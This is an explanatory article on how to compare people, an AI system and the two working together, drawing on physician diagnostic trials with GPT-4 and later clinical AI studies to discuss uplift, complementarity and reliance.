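# When an AI system alone outperforms experts working with the same AI

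## How to compare people, an AI system, and the two together

An AI system can improve its users' work and still do better alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported scores of roughly 74% for physicians without GPT-4, 76% for physicians with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The difference between the two groups of physicians was small enough to be chance.

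In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Researchers who study how people use computers have since asked when a person and a machine together can outperform either one alone. The answer matters because hospitals, courts and security teams mostly keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, correct or steer the AI before its output takes effect. Testing whether that person improves the results requires scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

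### The three scores

The unassisted score, H, is how well people do on the task without the AI system being tested, though they may have other help, such as a search engine or a reference book. The assisted score, T, is how well people do when they have the AI system and give the final answer themselves. The AI-alone score, A, is how well the system does when no participant changes its answers, though somebody still has to write the prompt.

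Uplift is how much better people perform with the AI than alone (T minus H). Available uplift is how much they would gain by adopting the AI's answers unchanged (A minus H). People who catch the AI's mistakes can gain more than this.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments on AI users, avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes improvement. It also lists conflicting uses of the term. The UK AI Safety Institute has associated uplift studies with bad actors, while OpenAI has used the word for the change from one model version to the next. When uplift is calculated as a simple difference, it can be zero or negative.

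Complementarity means that T is higher than both H and A. Complementarity failure means that T is below the better of the two. A study can find positive uplift and complementarity failure at once, because uplift compares T only with H.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyses seven clinical studies in which clinicians first answered unaided, then saw an AI's answer, then gave a final answer. In one study, medical professionals at the University Hospital of Siena read electrocardiograms with advice from a simulated AI system. They scored 59% unassisted and 66% assisted, while the AI scored 70%. Uplift was therefore about 7 of the 11 points separating them from the AI, and they still finished about 4 points below it. Uplift was positive in all seven studies, though sometimes by only a point, and in four of them the clinicians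 with the AI scored below the AI alone.

Complementarity is a narrow standard, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. It is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't measure the size of a gain or the time and effort it took. It is also purely relative. If people and the AI each score 30% alone and the pair scores 35%, the pair achieves complementarity despite being wrong 65% of the time. A pair that scores 94% does not achieve it if the AI alone scores 95%.

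Averages can also mislead because T can exceed both H and A even when no participant beats the higher of their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose half the participants would score 60 alone and half would score 90, so that H is 75, and the AI scores 80. If the weaker half copies the AI and the stronger half ignores it, T is 85. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested for this in a classroom game with 69 participants who managed stock for a simulated product. On a scale of normalised profit, people with a standard ordering formula averaged 0.466, a language model with the same formula averaged 0.482, and people who saw the model's recommendation and reasoning had the highest average, 0.534.

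Each participant played a given product in only one condition, so the researchers couldn't observe any person's gain directly. They instead proved a lower bound on the share of people who scored higher with the AI than either they or the AI would have scored alone. For any score t, they started with the share of people for whom the better of those two solo scores was at or below t, then subtracted the share of assisted people who scored at or below t. The bound is the largest such difference across all values of t. It was between 30% and 60% of participants, depending on the product, with wide margins of error. Sorting strong participants from weak ones can't explain the whole result.

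### When the pair falls below the AI

T, H and A show whether a pair falls short of its AI, but they don't show where it loses the points. Where every answer is simply right or wrong, one can split the items by whether the AI got them right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities for this purpose. For an assisted person, q1 is the chance of being right when the AI is right, and q0 is the chance of being right when the AI is wrong. The AI is right on a share A of the items and wrong on the remaining 1 − A, so

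T = A·q1 + (1 − A)·q0

This is bookkeeping and assumes nothing about psychology. A·q1 is the share of items on which a correct AI answer survives the person's handling, and (1 − A)·q0 is the share on which the person puts a wrong AI answer right. To see when the pair at least matches the AI, set T ≥ A and subtract A·q1 from both sides:

(1 − A)·q0 ≥ A·(1 − q1)

A person working with an AI system may correct some of its wrong answers and replace some of its correct answers with wrong ones. The pair is at least as accurate as the AI alone only if the corrections are at least as common as the new errors.

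Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time (A = 0.90) and a person corrects half its errors (q0 = 0.50). Out of 1,000 items, the AI gets 100 wrong and the person corrects 50 of them. The pair does worse than the AI alone if the person also changes more than 50 of the AI's 900 correct answers, about 5.6%, to wrong ones.

With a weaker AI, the person can spoil a much larger share of correct answers before the pair does worse than the AI alone. At an AI accuracy of A = 0.70, the AI makes 300 errors per 1,000 and the same person repairs 150, so the pair breaks even if the person spoils 150 of the 700 correct answers, or 21.4%. At A = 0.99, the pair breaks even at 5 of 990, or about 0.5%. The break-even rate is q0·(1 − A)/A, where q0 is the share of the AI's errors that the person repairs. A reviewer who improved the results of last year's model can therefore worsen those of a more accurate model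 this year while reviewing in the same way.

Half is also a generous guess for q0. If the person catches only a fifth of the errors at A = 0.90, the tolerance drops to 2.2%.

Campagner and colleagues published counts that allow this calculation on real decisions. In their electrocardiogram study, the AI was wrong on 252 of 840 decisions, and the clinicians' final answers were right on 72 of those, so q0 was 29%. The AI was right on the other 588, and the clinicians' final answers were wrong on 102 of those, so q1 was 83%. The clinicians therefore finished with 30 fewer correct answers than the AI alone. In a study of spinal X-rays, clinicians corrected more of the AI's answers than they spoiled. The AI was wrong on 64 of 288 decisions, and the clinicians' final answers were right on 55 of those. They were wrong on only 25 that the AI got right. Their final answers were right 88% of the time,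 compared with 78% for the AI alone and 79% for the clinicians unaided.

Splitting the clinicians' first answers in the same way shows how the advice affected them. Before seeing it, the electrocardiogram readers were right on 71% of the items the AI had right and 33% of the items it had wrong. After seeing it, they were right on 83% and 29%. The advice therefore raised their accuracy by 12 percentage points where it was correct and lowered it by 4 where it was wrong. Because the advice was correct on 70% of the items, the net uplift was positive.

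Campagner and colleagues also prove a version of the condition in terms of overrides, the cases where the person keeps their own answer against the AI's. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer on which both agree. Then the pair achieves complementarity if and only if the AI is wrong more often than right in the overrides. The electrocardiogram readers overrode the AI 173 times and were right in 71 of those cases.

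The identity applies only when answers are either right or wrong, but the physicians' trial, like many others, gave partial credit. The identity also requires a fixed AI answer for each item, which is easy to supply when the system displays one label and much harder when each participant has a different conversation with a chatbot.

### Why the AI-alone score is usually an added comparison

A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to groups, called arms. In the simplest design, one arm has the AI system and the other does not. Random assignment evens out differences in skill and motivation on average, so the difference between the arms' results, T minus H, estimates the effect of access to the AI. Researchers normally count everyone in their assigned arm, including people who had the AI but barely used it.

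Participants in the arm without AI may still get help from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that these participants may use commercial chatbots after hours. If that help works, it raises H and makes the measured uplift too small.

An AI-alone run has no participants to randomise, so researchers usually give the test items to the model themselves and grade its answers. Goh and colleagues, for instance, ran one carefully developed prompt three times and reported the result as a secondary analysis. The resulting AI-alone score (A) may be accurate. But subtracting the score of people working with the AI (T) from it doesn't isolate the effect of adding a person, because the two procedures usually also differ in who wrote the prompt, how long the work could take, and what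 materials were available.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, show how much the procedures for testing people with AI and AI alone can differ. They gave people with little biology experience access to several mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and (once it came out) Claude Opus 4, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Novices with the models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and the models alone often scored higher still. But the researchers collected the AI-alone scores separately, and on most tests the models answered from a single prompt with no worked examples. On a long virology task, four models had ten attempts each, refusals counted as zero, and the models did not receive a research paper that the novices were given. The refusals and the missing paper both lower the AI-alone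 scores, so the comparison on that task was, if anything, unfavorable to the models.

Sometimes researchers can't score the AI alone directly. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The researchers had the algorithm's recommendation for every case but often couldn't tell whether it was correct, because once a judge demands cash bail, no one learns what the arrested person would have done if released without it. The trial randomised only whether the judge saw the recommendation, and the researchers had to work out upper and lower bounds on how the algorithm alone would have compared. They estimated that it tended to do worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendation, so the AI alone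 does not always score highest of the three.

A study can make the AI alone a true arm by randomising cases instead of people, assigning each case at random to a person, a person with the AI, or the AI alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their framework allows this. Where the stakes are high, law or ethics may require a human decision, which rules out the AI-alone arm. Some tasks also have no AI-alone score because the AI cannot do them by itself. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a physical laboratory, where a chatbot cannot do the bench work.

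### Reliance and elicitation

Over-reliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and it lowers q0. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the AI's answer when it is right, and it lowers q1. At A = 0.90, a one-point fall in q1 lowers the pair's accuracy nine times as much as a one-point fall in q0, because the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong. A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which contrastive explanations, which set out the case for more than one answer, reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

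Elicitation means using prompts, context and tools to get a model's best work. Zhang and colleagues attribute their novices' shortfall to weak elicitation, and the laboratory trial raises the same possibility for its participants.

Poor elicitation is easy to mistake for under-reliance because in both cases the AI alone was right and the assisted person was wrong. The clinicians in the seven reanalysed studies all saw the AI's answer on the screen, so if it was correct and their final answer was wrong, they had rejected it. A person typing questions into a chatbot may never have received the correct answer that a researcher's prompt drew from the same model. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of what the model showed each participant.

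## Fifty physicians and GPT-4: the 2024 diagnostic trial

Goh and colleagues tested whether access to ChatGPT made doctors better at diagnosing patients. They ran the trial between 29 November and 29 December 2023 and published it in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2024. They recruited 50 US-licensed physicians through email lists at Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. Twenty-six were attendings, who have finished their training, and 24 were residents, who are still in training. Forty-four worked in internal medicine, and the median participant had three years in practice.

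The researchers randomly assigned 25 physicians to a group that had access to GPT-4, through the paid version of ChatGPT, plus any references they would normally consult, such as Google or the clinical reference UpToDate. The other 25 had only the references and were told not to use a language model. Everyone had an hour for up to six written cases, and the researchers asked them to put good answers ahead of finishing all six. Nobody received training in prompting GPT-4. Physicians in the GPT-4 group were free to ignore it, because the researchers wanted to see what happens when a hospital simply makes a chatbot available. All 22 whose chat logs survived used it.

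### The cases and the rubric

The six cases came from a set of 105 used in a 1994 study of diagnostic computer programs. Each describes a real patient's history, physical examination and test results at the first evaluation. The set has never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Four of the physician authors chose cases from a broad range of diseases, leaving out very rare diseases and cases with few plausible answers. They also rewrote phrases that would give a diagnosis away, describing "livedo reticularis", for example, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

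The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a syndicated New York Times article, summarises one case that the researchers released as an illustration. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon and put him on a blood thinner for 48 hours. He feels feverish and tired, he is newly anaemic, and waste that his kidneys should clear is building up in his blood. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which bits of plaque break off an artery wall and block blood vessels.

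Naming the disease was only part of the task. For each case the physicians filled in a grid that the researchers had adapted from structured reflection, a method in which doctors write down what speaks for and against each possible diagnosis. The graders then awarded points for each part of the grid:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses | 1 for each plausible one |
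| Findings that support each diagnosis | 0 if wrong or missing, 1 if partly correct, 2 if completely correct |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 0, 1 or 2, on the same basis |
| Final diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for one that is plausible or not specific enough |
| Up to three next steps, such as further tests | 0, 1 or 2 for each |

Each case is scored as a percentage of the available points, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that 92% of the diagnoses were right. The right final diagnosis earns two points, no more than a well-chosen follow-up test does. A doctor who recognises cholesterol embolism at once but lists no evidence against it loses points. One who gives the wrong diagnosis can still score fairly well, because the graders did not penalise sound reasoning about it.

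Two physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from, and met to discuss any pair of scores more than 10% apart. Their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for a test of clinical reasoning, but a different pair of graders might have scored some answers differently.

### The results

Physicians with GPT-4 completed 125 cases with a median score of 76%, while those without it completed 119 with a median of 74%. After adjusting for differences in case difficulty and physician ability, the researchers estimated that GPT-4 raised scores by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. That interval includes both a small loss and a gain that might well matter to a hospital. Goh and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. In *Augmentation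 or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) found clearer benefits in trials of narrower tasks, such as detecting cancers on mammograms.

The time results were similarly inconclusive. Physicians spent a median of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it. The adjusted saving was 82 seconds, but the confidence interval ran from 195 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost.

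On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of a correct answer were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4 (interval 0.7 to 2.8). When the researchers counted any answer that was at least partly correct, the odds were 1.9 times as high (0.9 to 4.0). Both estimates favour GPT-4, but chance could account for either. The chatbot may still have helped some physicians name the disease without improving their written reasoning.

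To score GPT-4 alone, a physician on the research team entered each case with a standard prompt and left the model's answers unaltered. The team did this three times in separate sessions and mixed the answers in with the physicians' before grading. GPT-4's median score was 92%. The researchers estimated that it scored 16 points above the physicians without GPT-4, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. That estimate comes from an adjusted model; the medians differ by 18 points. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that access to GPT-4 could have raised the physicians' scores by 16 points but raised them by 2.

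### How far to trust the gap

The AI-alone score comes from 18 answers, three for each of six cases. Repeating a case shows how much GPT-4's answers vary between runs, but not how well it would do on other cases. The statistical model therefore treats the three runs as attempts by a single participant, which is a large part of why the interval is 28 points wide. The scores also overlap, since a quarter of the answers from physicians with GPT-4 scored 87% or more and a quarter of GPT-4's own scored 82% or less.

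A more awkward problem is that complementarity failure is a claim about the physicians who had GPT-4, but the reported test compares the model alone with the physicians who didn't. Goh and colleagues write in their discussion that the model did significantly better than both groups, and *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), which reports a follow-up trial, describes physicians with the model as significantly worse than the model alone. But the 2024 article gives no estimate or interval for the difference between the model alone and physicians who had it.

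GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points above the control group, and the assisted physicians scored 2 points above it, so GPT-4 alone scored about 14 points above the assisted physicians. Most of the uncertainty in the 16-point estimate comes from the small number of AI-alone answers, so the interval around the 14 points should be about as wide, from roughly 0 to 28. The assisted physicians most likely fell well short of GPT-4 alone, but the results come much closer to being consistent with no gap than the scores of 92% and 76% suggest.

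Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same six cases to o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, and compared its answers with the scores from the original trial. Its median score was 97%. They estimated that it scored 18.6 points above the physicians with GPT-4 and 4.4 points above GPT-4 alone. This puts GPT-4 about 14 points above the physicians who used it, close to the gap in the original trial, but the comparison reuses that trial's scores and so doesn't independently confirm the gap. Six cases are also too few to establish much. The interval around the 18.6-point estimate ran from −2.0 to 39.3, so even a model with a median of 97% did not clearly beat the assisted physicians. By the time the study appeared in *Science*, as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning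 tasks* (2026), the researchers had dropped "superhuman" from the title and named these six cases among the tests on which they found no robust improvement over earlier models.

The blinding may also have been weaker for GPT-4's answers than for the physicians', since an experienced reader can often recognise a chatbot's prose. In a separate experiment on emergency patients, Brodeur and colleagues reduced every answer to a ranked list of diagnoses before grading. Asked to guess which lists came from an AI, one grader couldn't tell 84% of the time and the other 94%. Goh and colleagues don't describe such a step, and it would have been hard to apply to paragraphs of reasoning.

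GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and many later ones have overtaken it. One of them, o1-preview, scored 97% on the six cases, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. The trial is evidence of how physicians used a chatbot in late 2023, when most of them had little practice with one, rather than of what AI can do now.

### Different prompts, different working conditions

Part of the 14-point gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians using it may reflect differences in prompting skill rather than harm from having a doctor in charge. Goh and colleagues revised their prompt for GPT-4 repeatedly, following published advice on prompt design. Of the 25 physicians given GPT-4, 16 used ChatGPT less than once a month, including five who had never used it, and only three used it every week.

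The results by experience are weak evidence for that idea. Among physicians who used ChatGPT more than once a month, those with GPT-4 scored an estimated 5 points higher than those without it. Among less experienced physicians, those with GPT-4 scored an estimated 0.5 points lower. The interval for the experienced users ran from −7 to 16 points, and only nine of them were in the GPT-4 arm. Frequent users also aren't necessarily skilled at prompting.

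The test's format probably also favoured the model. A physician had about nine minutes to read a case, consult references and type three diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final answer and the next steps. GPT-4 can fill in every part of such a grid in seconds. A doctor short of time might know that a finding counts against a diagnosis but not write it down.

Allen Li makes a stronger version of this objection in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the text of a letter to *Science* about the o1-preview study. Li mainly criticizes a different rubric, which scores decisions about how to manage a patient. One of its questions offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests, so an answer that lists everything earns most of the points. Li argues that AI's lead is largest on rubrics of this kind and small or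 absent on tests of focused judgement, and he places the six diagnostic cases in the second group.

The objection applies only partly to Goh's trial. The diagnostic rubric gives credit for three diagnoses and three next steps, so GPT-4 could not have won by naming thirty diseases. A more complete answer can still score higher in the boxes for evidence, where a partly correct answer earns half the marks. Li's claim that the AI had little or no advantage on these cases is weaker, because it rests on the lack of statistical significance. o1-preview's estimated lead was about 20 points over the physicians without GPT-4 and 19 over those with it. With only six cases, a non-significant result leaves the size of that lead uncertain but doesn't show that it was small.

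Clinicians had also done much of the diagnostic work before anyone in the trial saw a case. They had questioned and examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which findings belonged in the summary. Jason Hom, one of the trial's authors, makes this point in *Can GPT-4 Improve Diagnostic Reasoning?* (Handler, 2024), a Stanford article, where he notes that a doctor admitting someone at two in the morning has to piece the story together from the patient, the family and the ambulance crew. The physicians in the trial had the same summaries as GPT-4, so this doesn't necessarily bias the comparison. But it removes the part of the job that a chatbot is least able to do by itself, and Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight. An article from epocrates, a medical reference service, cites the 92% and 76% without that warning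 in an account of the case for AI working alone. It describes them as scores "on real patient cases", when they are scores on edited summaries of such cases.

### What the chat logs add

Goh and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from prompting, since a language model's answers depend heavily on how the user asks. If so, hospitals could train doctors to write better prompts or build ready-made prompts into the software. The trial didn't test either remedy, but it recorded what the physicians typed and what GPT-4 replied. Two of the authors read that record and drew different lessons from it.

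Jonathan Chen told the New York Times, in the article that The Star carried, that physicians were treating GPT-4 like a search engine, asking narrow questions such as whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. He said only a fraction of them realised that they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer. Adam Rodman said the doctors didn't listen to GPT-4 when its answers contradicted theirs. Chen's explanation is poor elicitation and Rodman's is under-reliance. Both can be true of different physicians, or of the same physician on different cases.

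Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, tested Chen's explanation. They expected that physicians who gave GPT-4 more of the case would get fuller replies and score higher. Three physicians coded the logs from 95 of the trial's cases, by 22 participants, according to the most text the participant had entered. Participants had pasted in the whole case, pasted selected parts, summarised it in their own words, or typed short queries. The researchers coded a second trial, on patient management, the same way. Pasting the whole case and typing short queries were the most common approaches, and no approach was associated with higher scores in either trial.

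Interviews with 22 physicians, some of them from the trials, help explain why doctors hold back information they could easily paste. One assumed that a whole case would "overwhelm ChatGPT". Another summarised the case because pasting it felt like outsourcing all the thinking. Others already had an answer in mind and wanted a single fact to complete it.

This counts against the simplest version of the prompting explanation. The cases included the questions to answer, so a physician who pasted in everything gave GPT-4 much of what the researchers gave it. If the main problem were text left out of the prompts, those physicians should have done better than the others.

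But this evidence is far from decisive, because the physicians chose their own approach. Those who were stumped may have been more likely to paste in the whole case, which would lower the scores of the group that pasted and hide any benefit of pasting. Siden and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also could not code the instructions that accompanied the text, such as a request to argue against the leading diagnosis, so better prompting of that kind remains a possible explanation.

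Rodman's reading gets some support from *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 22 physicians who used GPT-4 on three mock cases. It describes the "physician as filter", meaning that doctors used their own knowledge to pick out the relevant parts of a reply and to decide how far to trust it. GPT-4 can still remind these doctors of a possibility they had forgotten. Filtering works much less well when a doctor is confidently wrong, because the doctor judges the reply using the same mistaken knowledge. However, these are doctors' descriptions of their own habits, and nobody has measured how much filtering lowered scores in the trial.

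The saved logs could narrow this down. Siden and colleagues coded what the physicians typed but did not assess the accuracy of GPT-4's replies. If graders applied the trial's rubric to those replies, low marks would point to how the physicians prompted GPT-4. High marks would mean that the loss came later, when a physician rejected a good answer or accepted it but ran out of time to write it all down. *From Tool to Teammate* instead changed the chatbot, giving physicians a custom version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a case together.

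## Later physician trials and the dispute over AI care without doctors

Later trials found much smaller gaps between physicians using an AI system and the same system working alone, from zero to about five points, compared with 14 in the 2024 trial of GPT-4. But none found physicians clearly ahead of the AI they were using. In August 2026, an essay in *JAMA* argued that for some medical tasks, the best care may soon involve no doctor.

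### Treatment decisions

One day after the diagnostic trial opened, the same research group began a second trial, on decisions about patient care rather than diagnosis. Such decisions often have several defensible answers. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2-centimetre nodule found by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to return, while repeated scans may suit one who doesn't have long to live.

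The researchers recruited 92 physicians through the same three institutions and ran the trial from 30 November 2023 to 21 April 2024. The set-up followed that of the diagnostic trial. Each group had 46 physicians, who were given an hour to work through up to five written cases adapted from real patients. This time the cases unfolded in stages, and physicians could not revise earlier answers after receiving new information.

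For each case, a panel of five experts agreed on the answers that would earn points. One case concerns a 72-year-old who develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after gallbladder surgery. It is worth 23 points, divided among the first tests, the decision about blood thinners and the plan for monitoring. The panels gave credit for every answer they found reasonable, so a score of 40% isn't a failing mark.

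Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. After adjusting for differences between cases and physicians, the researchers estimated that access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 7.3 points above the unassisted physicians (−0.7 to 15.4). Physicians using GPT-4 scored an estimated 0.9 of a point lower than they would have by adopting its answers unchanged. The AI-alone score comes from only 25 answers, five per case, so the interval for that difference is wide, running from a 9-point lead for GPT-4 to a 7-point lead for the physicians using it. Even so, the interval makes a 14-point gap look unlikely on these cases.

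Poor prompting therefore can't easily explain all of the 2024 gap. Physicians from the same institutions, using the same chatbot in overlapping months and with only basic instruction, came close to the score it achieved alone on a different task. They were somewhat more practised, since 26 of the 46 used GPT more than once a month, compared with nine of 25 in the diagnostic trial. Physicians also had more room to contribute on the treatment task. GPT-4 scored 92% on the diagnostic cases, so a physician who left out something it had found could gain few other points to make up for it. On the treatment cases it missed more than half of the points, and physicians could earn some of those themselves.

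Physicians lost no points for wrong answers, so one who copied everything GPT-4 offered and added one good idea would have beaten it. Even a tie is therefore slightly disappointing, and on average the assisted physicians did not beat GPT-4 alone. They may have left out about as much as they added, run short of time, or received poorer replies than the research team's prompt produced.

Scoring of this kind also favours long answers. Each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, and adjusting for length cut the estimated benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7). The bias towards long lists that Allen Li complained about could therefore explain some of the gain, though probably not all of it. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. One grader, who didn't know which group had written each answer, found potential for severe harm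 about equally often in both groups (7.7% with GPT-4, 7.5% without).

### Letting the AI answer first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six diagnostic cases from 2024 but changed both the chatbot and the procedure for using it. Their customised GPT-4 analysed the case, set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, criticised each proposed diagnosis and invited discussion. A facilitator showed the physicians how to paste in the whole case.

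Seventy physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers randomly assigned small-group sessions to one of two routines. In the first, 27 physicians read the AI's analysis before writing their answers. In the second, 43 physicians wrote their answers using ordinary references, gave them to the AI along with the case, and then kept or revised them.

Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%. The unassisted average was 75%. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, based on 30 of its opening analyses from the AI-first sessions. (The abstract gives 90%, which is close to the median.) The AI still scored higher than the assisted physicians, but the gap had shrunk from 14 points to 2 or 5, depending on when physicians saw the AI's analysis, and was not statistically significant.

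Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the redesigned collaboration. That is plausible, but their trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so the comparison is with different physicians tested a year earlier. Far fewer of the later group were new to generative AI. The 75% also comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who then consulted the AI, not from a separate group, and people who answer twice may improve just by looking again. The AI-first physicians answered only once, which makes their estimated gain of 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) more trustworthy than the other group's 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6).

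The order of work made little difference to the total score. The AI-first group led by 3 points (interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group led by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16).

One possible reason is that the AI was copying the doctors. The researchers had told the system to disregard the physician's answers in its own analysis. But in a sample of 58 cases, the system's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same effect in simulated consultations with eight models from five developers. In those consultations, a clinician's reasoning sometimes improved the model's answers and sometimes made them worse.

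Researchers test the AI alone with prompts that contain no doctor's theory, but a doctor who includes one may get a worse answer. This complicates any comparison between the AI alone and a doctor using it. When the doctor using the AI does worse, it may look as if the doctor rejected good advice, but the doctor's own prompt could have led the AI to give poor advice.

When physicians in the AI-second group revised their answers, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But these changes are measured from the physicians' own first answers, so they don't show how many good suggestions the physicians turned down.

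Medical students have done better still. In a randomised trial on rheumatology cases, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that students with a language model outperformed both the model alone and students with conventional resources. The students with the model also took longer over each case, averaging 505 seconds against 287 for those with conventional resources.

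### Certified software that saved time but not errors

In September 2026, several outlets reported that certified diagnostic software had made doctors faster but no more accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) identifies the original paper as a medRxiv preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues on a trial called ALLIANCE. The software, Prof. Valmed, is a language model that has had European clearance for medical use since March 2025.

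MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway each worked on three rheumatology cases taken from published reports. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. Half had access to Prof. Valmed, a retrieval-augmented language model. The other half could use anything except a language model, according to Veeva's copy of the trial registration, *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*.

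All the physicians attempted a diagnosis before consulting their assigned tools. The share of cases in which their leading diagnosis was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources. Without the second group, the 11-point improvement with Prof. Valmed would have looked like an effect of the software. This is a reason for caution about the AI-second result in Everett's trial, although the physicians in that trial had already used their references before giving a first answer.

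Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time. The available uplift was therefore slightly negative, so physicians could not have expected to gain by copying its answers. With only three cases, a system that always gets the same one right scores exactly 33.3%, so the score is weak evidence of its ability in rheumatology generally. When the researchers counted an answer as correct if any of the three suggested diagnoses was right, the group with the software scored 49.2%, the control group 39.2% and the software alone 47.6%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be due to chance.

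Physicians using Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others. They also became more confident than their results warranted. Before using the software, they rated their confidence at 39% on average and were right 22% of the time. Afterwards, they rated it at 57% and were right 33% of the time. The researchers found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, the opposite of Adam Rodman's explanation for the 2024 result. If physicians mostly accept the software's suggestions, their accuracy should end up close to the software's, as it did here.

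### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The largest lead for an AI over doctors comes from a study that reported no group of doctors using the AI. Microsoft researchers first described it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model, the Gatekeeper, releases information from the case file in response. The researchers' system, MAI-DxO, directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who debate what to ask next and when to settle on a diagnosis.

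In that first version, MAI-DxO reached 85.5% accuracy and 21 experienced physicians reached 20%. Fortune (2025) reported that the physicians could not consult textbooks, colleagues or generative AI. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that conditions like these leave out the complexity of real practice.

The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, partly addresses the objection. Park (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24, reports scores of 83% for MAI-DxO, 22% for physicians without references and 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. Physicians with references therefore scored 14 points higher than those without, but still 47 points lower than MAI-DxO. On a second set of cases, from emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

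Lapid (2026), in the Reuters report *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, confirms that the comparison physicians had textbooks and the internet but doesn't mention whether they had to avoid AI. If they could use it, or if their search engine answered with it, their 36% score was not purely unassisted. The physicians were also generalists working alone. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report for InternetUA, points out that hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or teams, whom the study did not test. Syzov also notes that MAI-DxO got its best results when running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that stronger underlying models account for much of the improvement.

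In 2025 Microsoft called the technology a "complement to doctors". Its published scores don't include a doctor using the system, so they don't test that description.

The table lists the main scores, with the 2024 trial's for comparison. The rows measure different things, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Study | AI system and date | Unassisted (H) | Assisted (T) | AI alone (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
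| Diagnosis, 2024 trial (medians) | GPT-4, late 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
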